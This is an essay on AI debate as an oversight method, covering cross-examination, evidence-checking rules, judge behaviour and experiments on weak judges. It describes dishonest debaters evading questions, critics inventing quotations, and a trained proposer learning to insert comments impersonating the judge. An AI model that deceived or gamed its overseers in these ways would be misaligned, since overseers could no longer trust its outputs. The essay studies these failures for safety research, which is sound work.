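Such a copy is easy to make with a language model because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, one can query the same model after removing messages from its context (its input text). If Alice reasoned privately before making the claim, the copy should keep that reasoning, or it may lack the information to explain what she meant. The judge spends no time on the questioning until Bob quotes an answer.

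Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a dispute over how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but Alice says nine. She claims that five of them are no greater than 10, and Bob replies that only four are. Suppose she defends her five by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. "Between 5 and 10" can mean two things:

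| Meaning | Primes in the range | Is her count of two right? | Do her two counts add up to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5, and at most 10 | 7 | No | Yes |
| At least 5, and at most 10 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because she counts 5 twice |

Alice is wrong either way, but she would like to choose the meaning after hearing Bob's objection. If he says the range contains only one prime, she can include 5. If he says she has counted 5 twice, she can leave it out.

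Bob therefore asks the earlier copy to define the range using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that the range is greater than 5 and at most 10, so Bob attacks the count of two, and the judge just has to see that 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have attacked the addition instead.

Alice's copies might not all give the same answer. If each copy has a 70% chance of giving one meaning and a 30% chance of giving the other, ten copies will produce both meanings about 97% of the time. Bob can then show the judge two conflicting answers.

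A dishonest Bob can use the same method against an honest Alice. If each of her copies answers correctly 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will slip, and the rules let Bob show the judge only the wrong answer. The debate would be fairer if software showed the judge how many copies gave each answer. A nine-to-one split looks like a slip, while a five-to-five split suggests that Alice never had a definite meaning.

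### From PSPACE to NEXP

Without cross-examination, debate can't settle questions outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who would win by searching every possible debate, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination extends debate to the class NEXP.

NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. The proofs may be exponentially long. NEXP is like NP, but with exponential limits instead of polynomial ones. It includes all of PSPACE, and most specialists believe it is larger.

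For example, a network might have 2^100 points, with a short rule that determines which points are linked. Alice claims that every point can be given one of three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Her proof would be a list of the colour of each point, which would be too long for anyone to write down or read.

With cross-examination, Alice doesn't have to write down the full list of colours. If her claim is false, any list she has in mind must give the same colour to some pair of linked points. Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of the first point and another copy for the colour of the second, then shows the judge that the answers match. He uses separate copies because a single copy, having heard the first question, could pick a different colour for the second point. If Alice's copies answer at random to avoid being caught, Bob can ask several of them about the same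 point and show that they disagree.

The method also works for long calculations. The copies' answers replace a full record of the calculation, and Bob uses them to narrow the dispute to a single step. If Alice then changes her answer for one of the bits in that step, Bob asks copies from the start of the debate for its value. If each copy gives the original value more than half the time, ten questions will produce it at least once with a probability of over 99.9%.

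For this to work, Bob has to know which questions to ask. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows everything the other knows, because they are copies of one model. Bob can then predict what Alice's copies will say or, if they are inconsistent, how often they will give each answer.

A reader of their report questioned this assumption, arguing that two copies of a person given different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and not know what the other had worked out. Another reader replied that the debaters could share their intermediate computations as well as their learned parameters, which would make them more like one model consulted twice. This second reader thought the uncertainty mattered less than whether the general approach would work at all.

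The NEXP result also assumes unlimited computing power. A real Bob could not search 2^100 points for a clash, so cross-examination does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem. Questioning Alice's copies shows what she meant, but they can't reveal an error if neither debater knows where it is.

Cross-examination is still useful when the debaters' computing power is limited. In the simplest protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed without it, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory a calculation needs. With cross-examination, the judge's work depends on the length of a single question put to a person instead of on memory, and it grows only slowly with the number of steps in the calculation.

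The debaters also use copies to make random choices that neither of them controls. Suppose Alice estimates a 75% probability that a person would say yes to a question, and the debate needs a definite answer to continue. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the copies choose 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, which counts as yes because it is below 0.75. Neither copy knows the other's number, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chooses at random.

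### Evasion, trick questions and unstable training

A copy has to reply to every question, but it may avoid saying whether a claim is true by objecting that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues answer that Alice then can't use the claim in her own argument, because Bob can quote the evasion. Bob can also reword the question to meet the objection, and if the copy still won't answer, he can show the judge its refusal. Barnes and colleagues accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

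The rule on refused points of information is a good model for how the judge should treat evasive answers. An evasive answer should make the judge less confident in any argument that depends on it, but it should not count as an admission that the opponent is right.

Trick questions came up when readers discussed how people could play the game, since nobody can copy a human debater. Barnes and colleagues suggested two versions:

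- **Going back.** If an answer surprises the questioner, the debaters return to the round it concerns, fix the answer and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a debater who is losing could keep going back forever.
- **Teams of two.** Each debater has a partner who waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the relevant point and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

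The team version had not been tested, and one reader found a problem with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team with a less than even chance of winning should make a challenge. Another reader called this a fatal flaw and proposed using yes-or-no questions, with a team losing if its two members disagreed. But the same reader saw that a challenger could then ask an irrelevant, obscure question, such as whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it, and two honest partners might well answer differently.

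Copies of an honest AI debater could also disagree over such a question, which is a good reason not to make inconsistency an automatic loss. In the version for AI debaters, conflicting answers are only evidence, and the judge can ignore them if the question is irrelevant to the dispute.

Training may be a harder problem. A dishonest debater's copies need to agree with one another but be unpredictable to the opponent, which is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical. Partners lose unless they choose the same move, and they can't coordinate in secret. Each team can work out any method the other uses to settle on a move, and choose the move that beats it.

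The researchers thought the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, so at least one debater could always gain by changing strategy. In training, the debaters might keep adapting to each other's strategies without settling on honest answers. The report lists this as an open concern and offers no solution. Another listed concern is that a dishonest debater might use cross-examination to cause delay or confusion and force a draw. The researchers proposed looking for strategies that do this and changing the rules to prevent them.

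It would be sensible to try cross-examination first in debates held to settle a single question, because these involve no training that it could disrupt.

### Questions from the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that questions from the judge had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary experiments with the model Qwen3.5-122B, a result it describes as consistent with what Khan and colleagues found. The main experiments therefore left out judges' questions. A small benefit could have gone undetected, but there is little reason to spend much of the judge's time on questions.

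An opponent's questions could still be more helpful than a judge's. A judge who knows less than the debaters often won't know what to ask. In the example of the primes, the judge would first have to notice that "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous, while Bob is already looking for this kind of weakness. A debater questioned by the judge between rounds can also fit its answer to the debate so far, which an earlier copy of the debater can't do.

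There is less evidence about cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues said it seemed to help in practice, but they based this on several examples from their physics debates, not on a comparison of judge accuracy with and without it. I would want that comparison before making cross-examination a standard rule. It should include a version in which debaters question the current opponent, to show whether questioning an earlier copy is worth the extra effort.

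### Rules against false evidence

A debater can be consistent and still rely on invented evidence. The National Speech & Debate Association's rules for 2025–26 define several evidence violations and set a penalty for each. The last column of the table covers whether software could detect the violation by searching the source for the exact words the debater put in quotation marks.

| Violation | Penalty | Would an exact search catch it? |
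|---|---|---|
| Non-existent evidence: the debater can't or won't produce the source, or the source doesn't contain the evidence | Loss and disqualification from the tournament | Yes, for quotations |
| Distortion: adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion | Loss and disqualification from the tournament | Yes, if the change is inside the quotation |
| Ellipsis: leaving out part of a quoted passage, unless the original has the same gap | Loss | Yes |
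| Clipping: claiming to have read out a whole marked passage after skipping some of it | Loss | Not needed when the judge reads the text |
| Straw argument: presenting a view as the author's own when the author raised it only to refute or describe it | Loss | No |

A team can formally accuse its opponents of distortion, clipping or using non-existent evidence. The judge then stops the debate and examines the evidence. The accused team loses if the accusation is correct, and otherwise the accusers lose. This discourages frivolous accusations, but it creates the same incentives as objections did in the physics debates. A team that expects to win may let a real distortion pass, and one that expects to lose may make an accusation that will probably fail.

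Debaters can avoid this risk by criticising the evidence in an ordinary speech, where the judge treats the criticism like any other argument. An AI debate needs neither option when software can check the quotation with very little computation.

### What a checked quotation proves

Software can check quotations from the debate itself as well as from outside sources, such as the stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment. In the physics debates, for example, the judge could trust that each numbered reference stood for exactly the right text. A similar check might have stopped the critic in Kenton and colleagues' training runs from inventing quotations.

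If a quotation fails the check, the software can return the speech to the debater for correction before the judge sees it. The debater then gains nothing from a false quotation, so the rules don't need a penalty as severe as disqualification, which might teach a model to avoid quoting altogether.

A quotation can match its source exactly and still mislead. Suppose an engineer's report says, "It is not true that the bridge is safe." A debater could quote the last four words, and the software would find them in the report. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this, but it would not help if the report said, "Early tests suggested that the bridge was safe. Later tests found cracks." A debater could quote only the first sentence. If the source is a story, a debater could quote a character who is lying.

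The opponent can answer by quoting what comes next, but this uses up some of its word limit. When a debater in an American tournament supplies copied pages as the source of a quotation, the National Speech & Debate Association also requires the pages before and after. An AI debate could let the opponent show the judge a few sentences on either side of a quotation without counting them towards the limit.

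Paraphrases need a different check because there are no exact words to search for. Under the tournament rules, a paraphrase must be as accurate as a quotation, and the debater must mark the lines it is based on. An AI debater could attach the original passage to each paraphrase. The software would then confirm that the passage is real, and the opponent could argue that it doesn't support the paraphrase.

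Checking individual quotations cannot reveal what a debater has left out. If two studies out of ten found that a drug works, a debater could quote both accurately and in context, and the judge would hear about the other eight only if the opponent brought them up. The label the judge sees should therefore read "appears in the source" rather than "verified", which a judge might take to mean that the claim is true.

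## What the judge may add or ignore

Software can confirm that a quotation is accurate, but the judge has to decide what it proves. The judge may also know something relevant that neither debater mentioned, or notice a mistake that the opponent missed. Tournaments mostly tell judges to ignore such knowledge and mistakes, because the result should depend on what the debaters said. An overseer of an AI debate has less reason to want this rule, since a judge who doesn't check the debaters' claims is easier to mislead.

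### Three views of the judge's own knowledge

Suppose a debater claims that a sugar tax halved obesity in Mexico within a year, and the opponent doesn't respond. Judges differ on what to do with the claim:

- A *tabula rasa* ("blank slate") judge, a common ideal in American policy debate, tries to bring no opinions or knowledge to the debate. This judge accepts the claim because nobody disputed it.
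- A judge at the world universities championships gives the claim little weight, because a well-informed person would find it hard to believe, but can't throw it out.
- An interventionist judge who knows that the claim is false ignores it, whatever the debaters said.

The 2015 World Universities Debating Championships manual describes what its imaginary "ordinary intelligent voter" knows. This person reads newspapers often and in depth, but not technical journals. They know that Syria is in the Middle East, but not how the Iraqi government has deployed its troops. If a debater mentions the Laffer curve (a graph relating tax rates to tax revenue) without explaining it, a judge who studied economics should give no more credit than one who has never heard of it. WSDC likewise tells judges at the schools championships not to let specialist knowledge interfere.

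Judges at the universities championships may not invent, complete or rebut arguments. According to the manual, judges who say that a speaker was "getting at a good point" without quite reaching it are making an excuse for inventing an argument they would have liked to hear.

The exception is that when a team had no chance to reply to an argument, judges estimate how well the argument would have stood up to a reply. Opening Government, for example, has finished both its speeches before Closing Opposition begins. A judge comparing the two teams should first check whether anything Opening Government said already answers Closing Opposition's case, and whether Closing Opposition dealt with it. The judge should also check whether Closing Opposition accepted a point of information from Opening Government. Any estimate should stay as close as possible to what the teams said.

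An AI judge could do the same with a claim in the last speech, but it may be too weak to guess what a good reply would have been. Giving the other side a short right of reply is safer.

### How often judges agree

Even the strictest of these approaches leaves the judge some discretion, so it matters how often judges who watch the same debate reach the same decision. Eric Barnes's *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* measured this at an invitational British Parliamentary tournament in 2014. (Beth Barnes, who worked on the physics debates, is a different person.) Panels of three experienced judges watched 20 debates, and each judge ranked the four teams in writing before the panel's discussion. Panels of three people who had never taken part in competitive debating watched the same debates after about half an hour of instruction.

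A ranking of four teams contains six comparisons between two teams. For each panel of three judges, Eric Barnes counted the comparisons on which each pair of judges disagreed and added the three counts. The total ranges from 0 to 12, because at least two of the three judges must agree on any one comparison. The last column below converts the average total into the chance that two judges disagreed about which of two teams was better.

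| Judges | Average disagreement on a panel | Chance that two judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 5.9 | 33% |
| Inexperienced | 6.5 | 36% |
| Random rankings | 8.9 | 49% |

No experienced panel agreed completely at first, and about 30% had a total of eight or more. The gap between experienced and inexperienced judges was small enough to be due to chance.

Panels may be more consistent than individuals. In five debates, two inexperienced panels watched and deliberated separately, and their final rankings differed on an average of only 0.8 of the six comparisons, though five debates are too few to be sure.

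These figures suggest how much noise a judge's discretion could add to an AI debate, where one answer is correct. If judges made independent mistakes and disagreed 33% of the time, each would be right about 79% of the time, and a majority vote of three about 89%. But judges who share a bias will make the same mistakes, and measuring agreement won't reveal them.

Tournament judges seem to have biases. Falkenstien compared teams from North America, Europe and Australasia and found that a team was more likely to advance in early knockout rounds if the panel included a judge from its home region. In American college policy debate, Trice (2001) found that men were 7% more likely than women to win an extra debate, and attributed at least part of the gap to sex rather than talent. Four-fifths of the judges in those debates were men, though this doesn't show that the judging caused the gap.

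An AI judge from the same model family as a debater may resemble a judge from a team's home region. It may find the debater's reasoning familiar and miss the same errors the debater does.

### Judges that check and judges that summarise

WUDC judges may not rebut arguments on the debaters' behalf. Applying this ban to AI judges would be a mistake if the results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* hold more widely. The paper compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy, which has no critic. In the debates, one model played both roles, and the critic chose whether to agree. A weaker judge from the same model family then decided whether the solution was correct.

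The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The last two columns of the table give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge tested the solution itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
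|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains are in percentage points of macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for accepting or rejecting everything. For correct solutions, precision (*P*) is the share of the solutions the judge accepted that were correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of correct solutions it accepted. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong solutions. A judge that accepted all of Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions would be right about 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38.

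Debate clearly helped in the first three rows and made no significant difference in the last two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points, because consultancy improved. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the criticism instead of summarising it. In the two cases without a gain, the critic was no better than a judge who had seen only the solution, and the judges checked less when there was a critic. Because the two problems occurred together, the experiments can't show whether solving just one would have been enough.

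The same team later published evidence that its judges may rely on the critic more than these figures suggest. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reported that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong, even though this judge had appeared to check nearly everything. They concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. But critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge might have struggled anyway. Asking the judge about the same solutions without the critic's speech would show how much harm the critic did.

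Elasky and colleagues also tested debate on competition mathematics, where it beat consultancy for two of three pairs of models. In one of these gains, with gpt-oss, macro-F1 was 0.75 for debate and 0.68 for consultancy, but it was also 0.75 when the judge saw only the solution. The proposer's extra speeches had apparently made the judge worse, and the critic only made up for this.

A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because debate led judges to accept and reject in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues responded with balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, whatever share of solutions the judge accepts. Measured this way, the three original gains were still 13 to 14 percentage points. The commenter also doubted that a critic who is free to agree provides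 much opposition. This is a more serious limitation, because nobody had trained these critics to win.

### When the judge should trust its own check

Forbidding judges to check for themselves would probably remove part of what made debate work in these experiments. But a weak judge can also overrule a critic who is right. Suppose the critic's opinion of a solution is right with probability *c*, and the judge follows it unless a check seems to show that the critic is mistaken. If the check catches a share *d* of the critic's mistakes but wrongly rejects a share *f* of its correct opinions, judge accuracy is

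*c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*d*.

Always following the critic gives an accuracy of *c*, so checking helps only if *d*/*f* is greater than *c*/(1 − *c*). If the critic is right 85% of the time, the check has to be almost six times as likely to reject a mistaken opinion as a correct one. If the critic is right half the time, the check only has to be more likely to reject a mistaken opinion than a correct one. Training a critic to win may make it less reliable, as happened when critics learned to condemn every proposal, and that makes the judge's own checks more useful.

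The judge should test specific claims, for instance by working through an input that supposedly breaks a program, and should not overrule the critic based on a general impression. If the judge finds a flaw that neither debater mentioned, it should describe the flaw and let the proposer answer briefly before the verdict. In a tournament, this would help one team against the other, but the overseer of an AI debate wants to know about the flaw no matter who finds it.

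### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A judge's own knowledge can also be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Fact-checkers had tested the claims against scientific articles. In each session, a judge gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant defending a randomly chosen answer over three rounds, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

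| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Among mainstream judges, it led consultancy by 15 points, partly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time. Among sceptics, debate's lead was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

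Judges were also too confident after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true (lower is better). Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

An October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). It had 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in speeches of up to 100 words. The study recruited 507 people across five conditions, and each took part in one session. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows accuracy before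 and after debate for people and for AI judges that had not been told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who spoke to a consultant instead went from 51% to 49%.

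The contrast in the study's title is about improvement. Five of these six AI models were still far more accurate than people after the debate, and most had little room to improve because they already knew the answers. The human result is also weaker than it looks. People in the debate condition happened to start ten points below those in consultancy and finished nine points above them. The percentages imply roughly 90 judges in one condition and 80 in the other, so the final gap could be due to chance.

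In another version, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Among judges given a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. These judges may have treated the belief as a role to play rather than an opinion to revise. Yet Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating particular people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for judges without a persona. An overseer who wants an AI judge to think like an "ordinary intelligent voter" should therefore test how that instruction affects accuracy.

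### Discussing or voting

WUDC panels spend up to 15 minutes trying to agree on a ranking, and vote only if they can't. The 2026 study suggests that judges of AI debates should usually vote without discussing the debate first. When the researchers combined people's separate answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a different condition, discussing the debate in small groups barely changed people's accuracy (63% before the discussion and 62% after).

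Discussion did more harm when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, lowering their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When the copies could disagree at the end, a judge in the minority was still more likely to give up a correct answer (26%) than a wrong one (18%). But discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from several models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

If judges vote separately instead of having to reach a consensus, the overseer can also see how often they disagree. If the overseer can run several judges, they should come from different model families.

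### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one debater is honest, and so to accept anything both debaters agree on. This goes further than the tabula rasa ideal, because the judge must accept an agreed claim even after finding a mistake in it.

The assumption has some merit, because a judge who knows much less than the debaters will often doubt things that are true, and an honest opponent would have objected to a falsehood. But the debaters may share a mistake. If each has a 10% chance of believing a given falsehood, both will believe it only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they are copies of one model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics erred mostly by agreeing with wrong solutions, and much less often by inventing objections to correct ones. A judge who took agreement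 as proof would have accepted those wrong solutions.

The assumption makes more sense as a default for claims the judge has no way to test. The judge should test any claims it easily can and report those that fail, even if both debaters accept them.

### Keeping misleading material from the judge

Some accurate information makes a judge's decision worse. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is "substantially outweighed" by the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury or wasting time. In a jury trial, the judge screens evidence for the jury, which decides the facts. In an AI debate, a separate model could similarly screen speeches before the judge reads them. This would avoid relying on instructions to disregard material, which often fail with jurors.

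Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right. A debater offers a vivid anecdote that justifies raising this to 55%, but the judge would raise it to 80%. The judge's estimate is five points too low without the anecdote and would be 25 points too high with it, so the judge is better off not seeing it. If the judge would raise the estimate only to 58%, the error would be three points and the anecdote should stay in. The word "substantially" in Rule 403 means that evidence also stays in when its harm only slightly exceeds its benefit.

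But to apply this test, the screener must understand the question better than the judge does, well enough to know that the anecdote justifies 55%. Such a screener would largely be deciding the debate, with nobody arguing against it. Under the single-flaw rule, it could reverse the result by deleting one objection. Debaters in training would also learn to write for the screener, or to persuade it that their opponent's best evidence is misleading.

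The screener should therefore remove only kinds of material that the overseer has listed in advance, such as insults, or a debater's claims about its own expertise. The overseer can choose these by showing the judge debates with known answers, with and without each kind of material, and banning a kind only if judges do better without it. (Not every exclusion in evidence law is worth testing. The privilege for conversations between lawyers and clients, for instance, protects their relationship and doesn't help a court find the truth.)

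The screener should see each passage without the question or the name of the side that wrote it, so that it is harder for the screener to favour an answer. If the screener removes something, the debater should get one chance to make the same point in plain words.

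## Testing a rule against debaters trained to win under it

In 2026 a former American policy debater argued on an online forum that designers of AI debates should study tournament rules, because decades of play have refined them. AI critics had just learned to save their attacks for the last turn, which policy debate already guarded against by barring new arguments in rebuttals and letting the affirmative speak last. The poster called policy debate's plans and counterplans ridiculous but thought its structure was worth borrowing.

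Two former debaters who had run experiments on AI debate disagreed. One had won the world's largest debating tournament, and the other had ranked highly in Lincoln-Douglas, an American one-on-one format. Between them, they argued that intense competition turns a format into a specialised game, that extra roles make self-play harder to analyse, and that people can learn more from human debate about how debate fails than about how to fix it.

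### How tournament formats drift

The history of American debate supports the charge about specialised games. In 1971, college coaches who disliked the speed and heavy use of evidence in policy debate founded what became the Cross Examination Debate Association. Its debates gradually came to resemble the policy debates they were meant to replace, and since 1996 it has used the same resolution as the National Debate Tournament. Lincoln-Douglas began around 1980 as a slower alternative about values, yet the Lincoln-Douglas debater in the forum exchange had practised on college policy debates. Public Forum began in 2002 for much the same reasons.

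Each new format was meant to fix problems with the previous one, but the incentives that had caused those problems remained. Many judges were former debaters, who could follow fast, technical speeches and probably rewarded them. Organizers also couldn't tell whether a new format made verdicts more accurate, since most motions have no agreed right answer.

Barnes and colleagues knew the right answers to their physics questions, so they could see when a dishonest debater was winning, change the rule and try again. That process led them to add cross-examination and then to discover obfuscated arguments. A tournament rule may be old without having been tested this way, so its age is weak evidence that it will work in AI debate, but the rule may still be worth testing.

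### What extra roles cost

Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play every role by picking one turn at random for each training question and sampling several versions of it. With two turns, about half of the training went to the proposer's solution. A high-school policy debate has 12 turns, counting cross-examination, so each turn would get about 8% of the training. Kenton and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players.

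Adding sides to a debate is worse than adding turns. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average score whatever the opponent does. That guarantee disappears with four teams, as in British Parliamentary debating, because two teams can gain at the expense of a third. This is a good reason not to copy the four-team format, but not a reason to reject a rule about late arguments or evidence in two-sided debates.

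A protocol that is easy to analyse may still fail in training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), for example, describes a failed attempt to train models under prover-estimator debate. The one-billion-parameter models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play, though they may have been too small to do better.

So far, human debate has taught more about failures than remedies. Rapid speech, for example, foreshadowed AI critics that win by writing at length. But researchers have hardly tested the remedies, so their poor record mostly reflects a lack of evidence. Not all the failures seen in untrained models persist after training, either. The former world champion found AI debaters too eager to agree, but the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues almost stopped conceding once it was rewarded for winning.

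### Setting up a fair comparison

The test needs questions with known answers, which the designer hides from the judge and keeps out of training. The audit that Elasky and colleagues recommend is worth running before testing any rule. The designer checks on a small labelled sample whether the critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the unaided judge does, then reads some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either check fails, they think extra rebuttals are unlikely to help. The same is probably true of most changes to the rules.

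The test itself should change one rule at a time and include two simpler procedures.

| Version | What comparing it with the new rule shows |
|---|---|
| Full debate without the rule | Whether the rule helps |
| Proposal and a single critique | Whether the later speeches are worth having |
| Consultancy | Whether opposition is worth having |

The starting protocol has to allow the rule to make a difference. A ban on late arguments, for example, needs a protocol with more than one speech per side. Some rules may work only in combination, so the designer should also test the final set of rules together.

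All versions should use the same total number of tokens. Otherwise, a rule that adds a speech may help only because it adds computation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested for this effect by giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one. On programming problems, the second consultant made no significant difference with the larger pair of Qwen models and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 percentage points with the smaller pair. Debate's advantage with the larger pair therefore did not come from extra text alone.

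The choice of judge matters at least as much. When the same researchers replaced the larger pair's judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Results under debate hardly changed, but the stronger judge was much better at assessing a consultant. Testing a rule with only one judge may measure a weakness that another judge won't have, so the test should include at least two.

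Judge accuracy can also hide a useless judge. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of them whether they are right or wrong. It will be right 77% of the time without distinguishing good proposals from bad. Designers should report false acceptances and false rejections separately. Kenton and colleagues combine them in the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

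*TP* is the number of correct proposals that the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number that it rejects. *FP* and *TN* are the same counts for wrong proposals. A perfect judge scores 1. The judge in the example scores 0, because the numerator is 76 × 1 − 19 × 4 = 0 and the denominator is positive.

A test should measure the accuracy of the proposals separately, because it can rise while the judge gets worse. It should also count invalid answers as failures. Before training, some of Guan and Hou's debates seemed to have perfectly calibrated estimates because the estimator received no penalty when it failed to give a valid probability.

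### Picking the most persuasive of many attempts

The designer then has to repeat the comparison with debaters trying to beat the rule. Arcadia Alignment did this without training by using best-of-*n* selection, which samples *n* speeches and keeps the one that does best with the judge. A larger *n* stands in for more training.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by answering yes or no, and its probability of saying yes served as the score. The researchers could then calculate the effect of any *n* without generating more text. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom among *N*, the chance that best-of-*n* selects it is

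(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The study had 50 solutions per question, so the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and a 33% chance when *n* is 20. To include the critic, the researchers first selected the critiques that most lowered each solution's score, then the solutions that scored highest against those critiques.

The main experiments used 28 questions on which Sonnet was right between 5% and 60% of the time. Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On programming problems, it made the proposer win more often, but its solutions became less accurate. Adding a critic reversed that decline in accuracy. Debate also beat a proposer given enough extra reasoning tokens to match the length of the critique and rebuttal on programming and puzzles, but the extra reasoning worked better for formal proofs.

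Selecting stronger critiques made no detectable difference overall, but it helped on half of the ten programming problems, mainly because the stronger critics found an input on which the program failed. In one of these problems, a random walk starts at the centre of a star, and the proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps needed to visit every point. For a star with two outer points, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and identified no fault, and the judge put the proposer's chance at 59%. When a strong critique gave the answer as 4, the judge lowered that chance to zero.

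The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one outer point, and each two-step trip back through the centre then has an even chance of reaching the other, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The critic was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong value, and the judge was still fully convinced. Selecting by verdict rewards whatever persuades the judge, which here was a bad calculation supporting a correct objection.

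A follow-up posted with the study suggests that much of the benefit of extra critiques comes from averaging a solution's results against many ordinary critiques. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

Although these results alone suggest that a critic needs no training, Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after preliminary runs in which critics that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results no better than having no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that best-of-*n* treats each question separately, whereas training can teach a proposer a trick that works on nearly all of them. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, doing so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by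 60%.

Best-of-*n* selection is unlikely to find a trick that the untrained model almost never uses. If the trick appears once in 10,000 solutions, a pool of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. Best-of-*n* can therefore show that a rule is easy to exploit, but a rule that passes this test may still fail against a debater trained to win under it.

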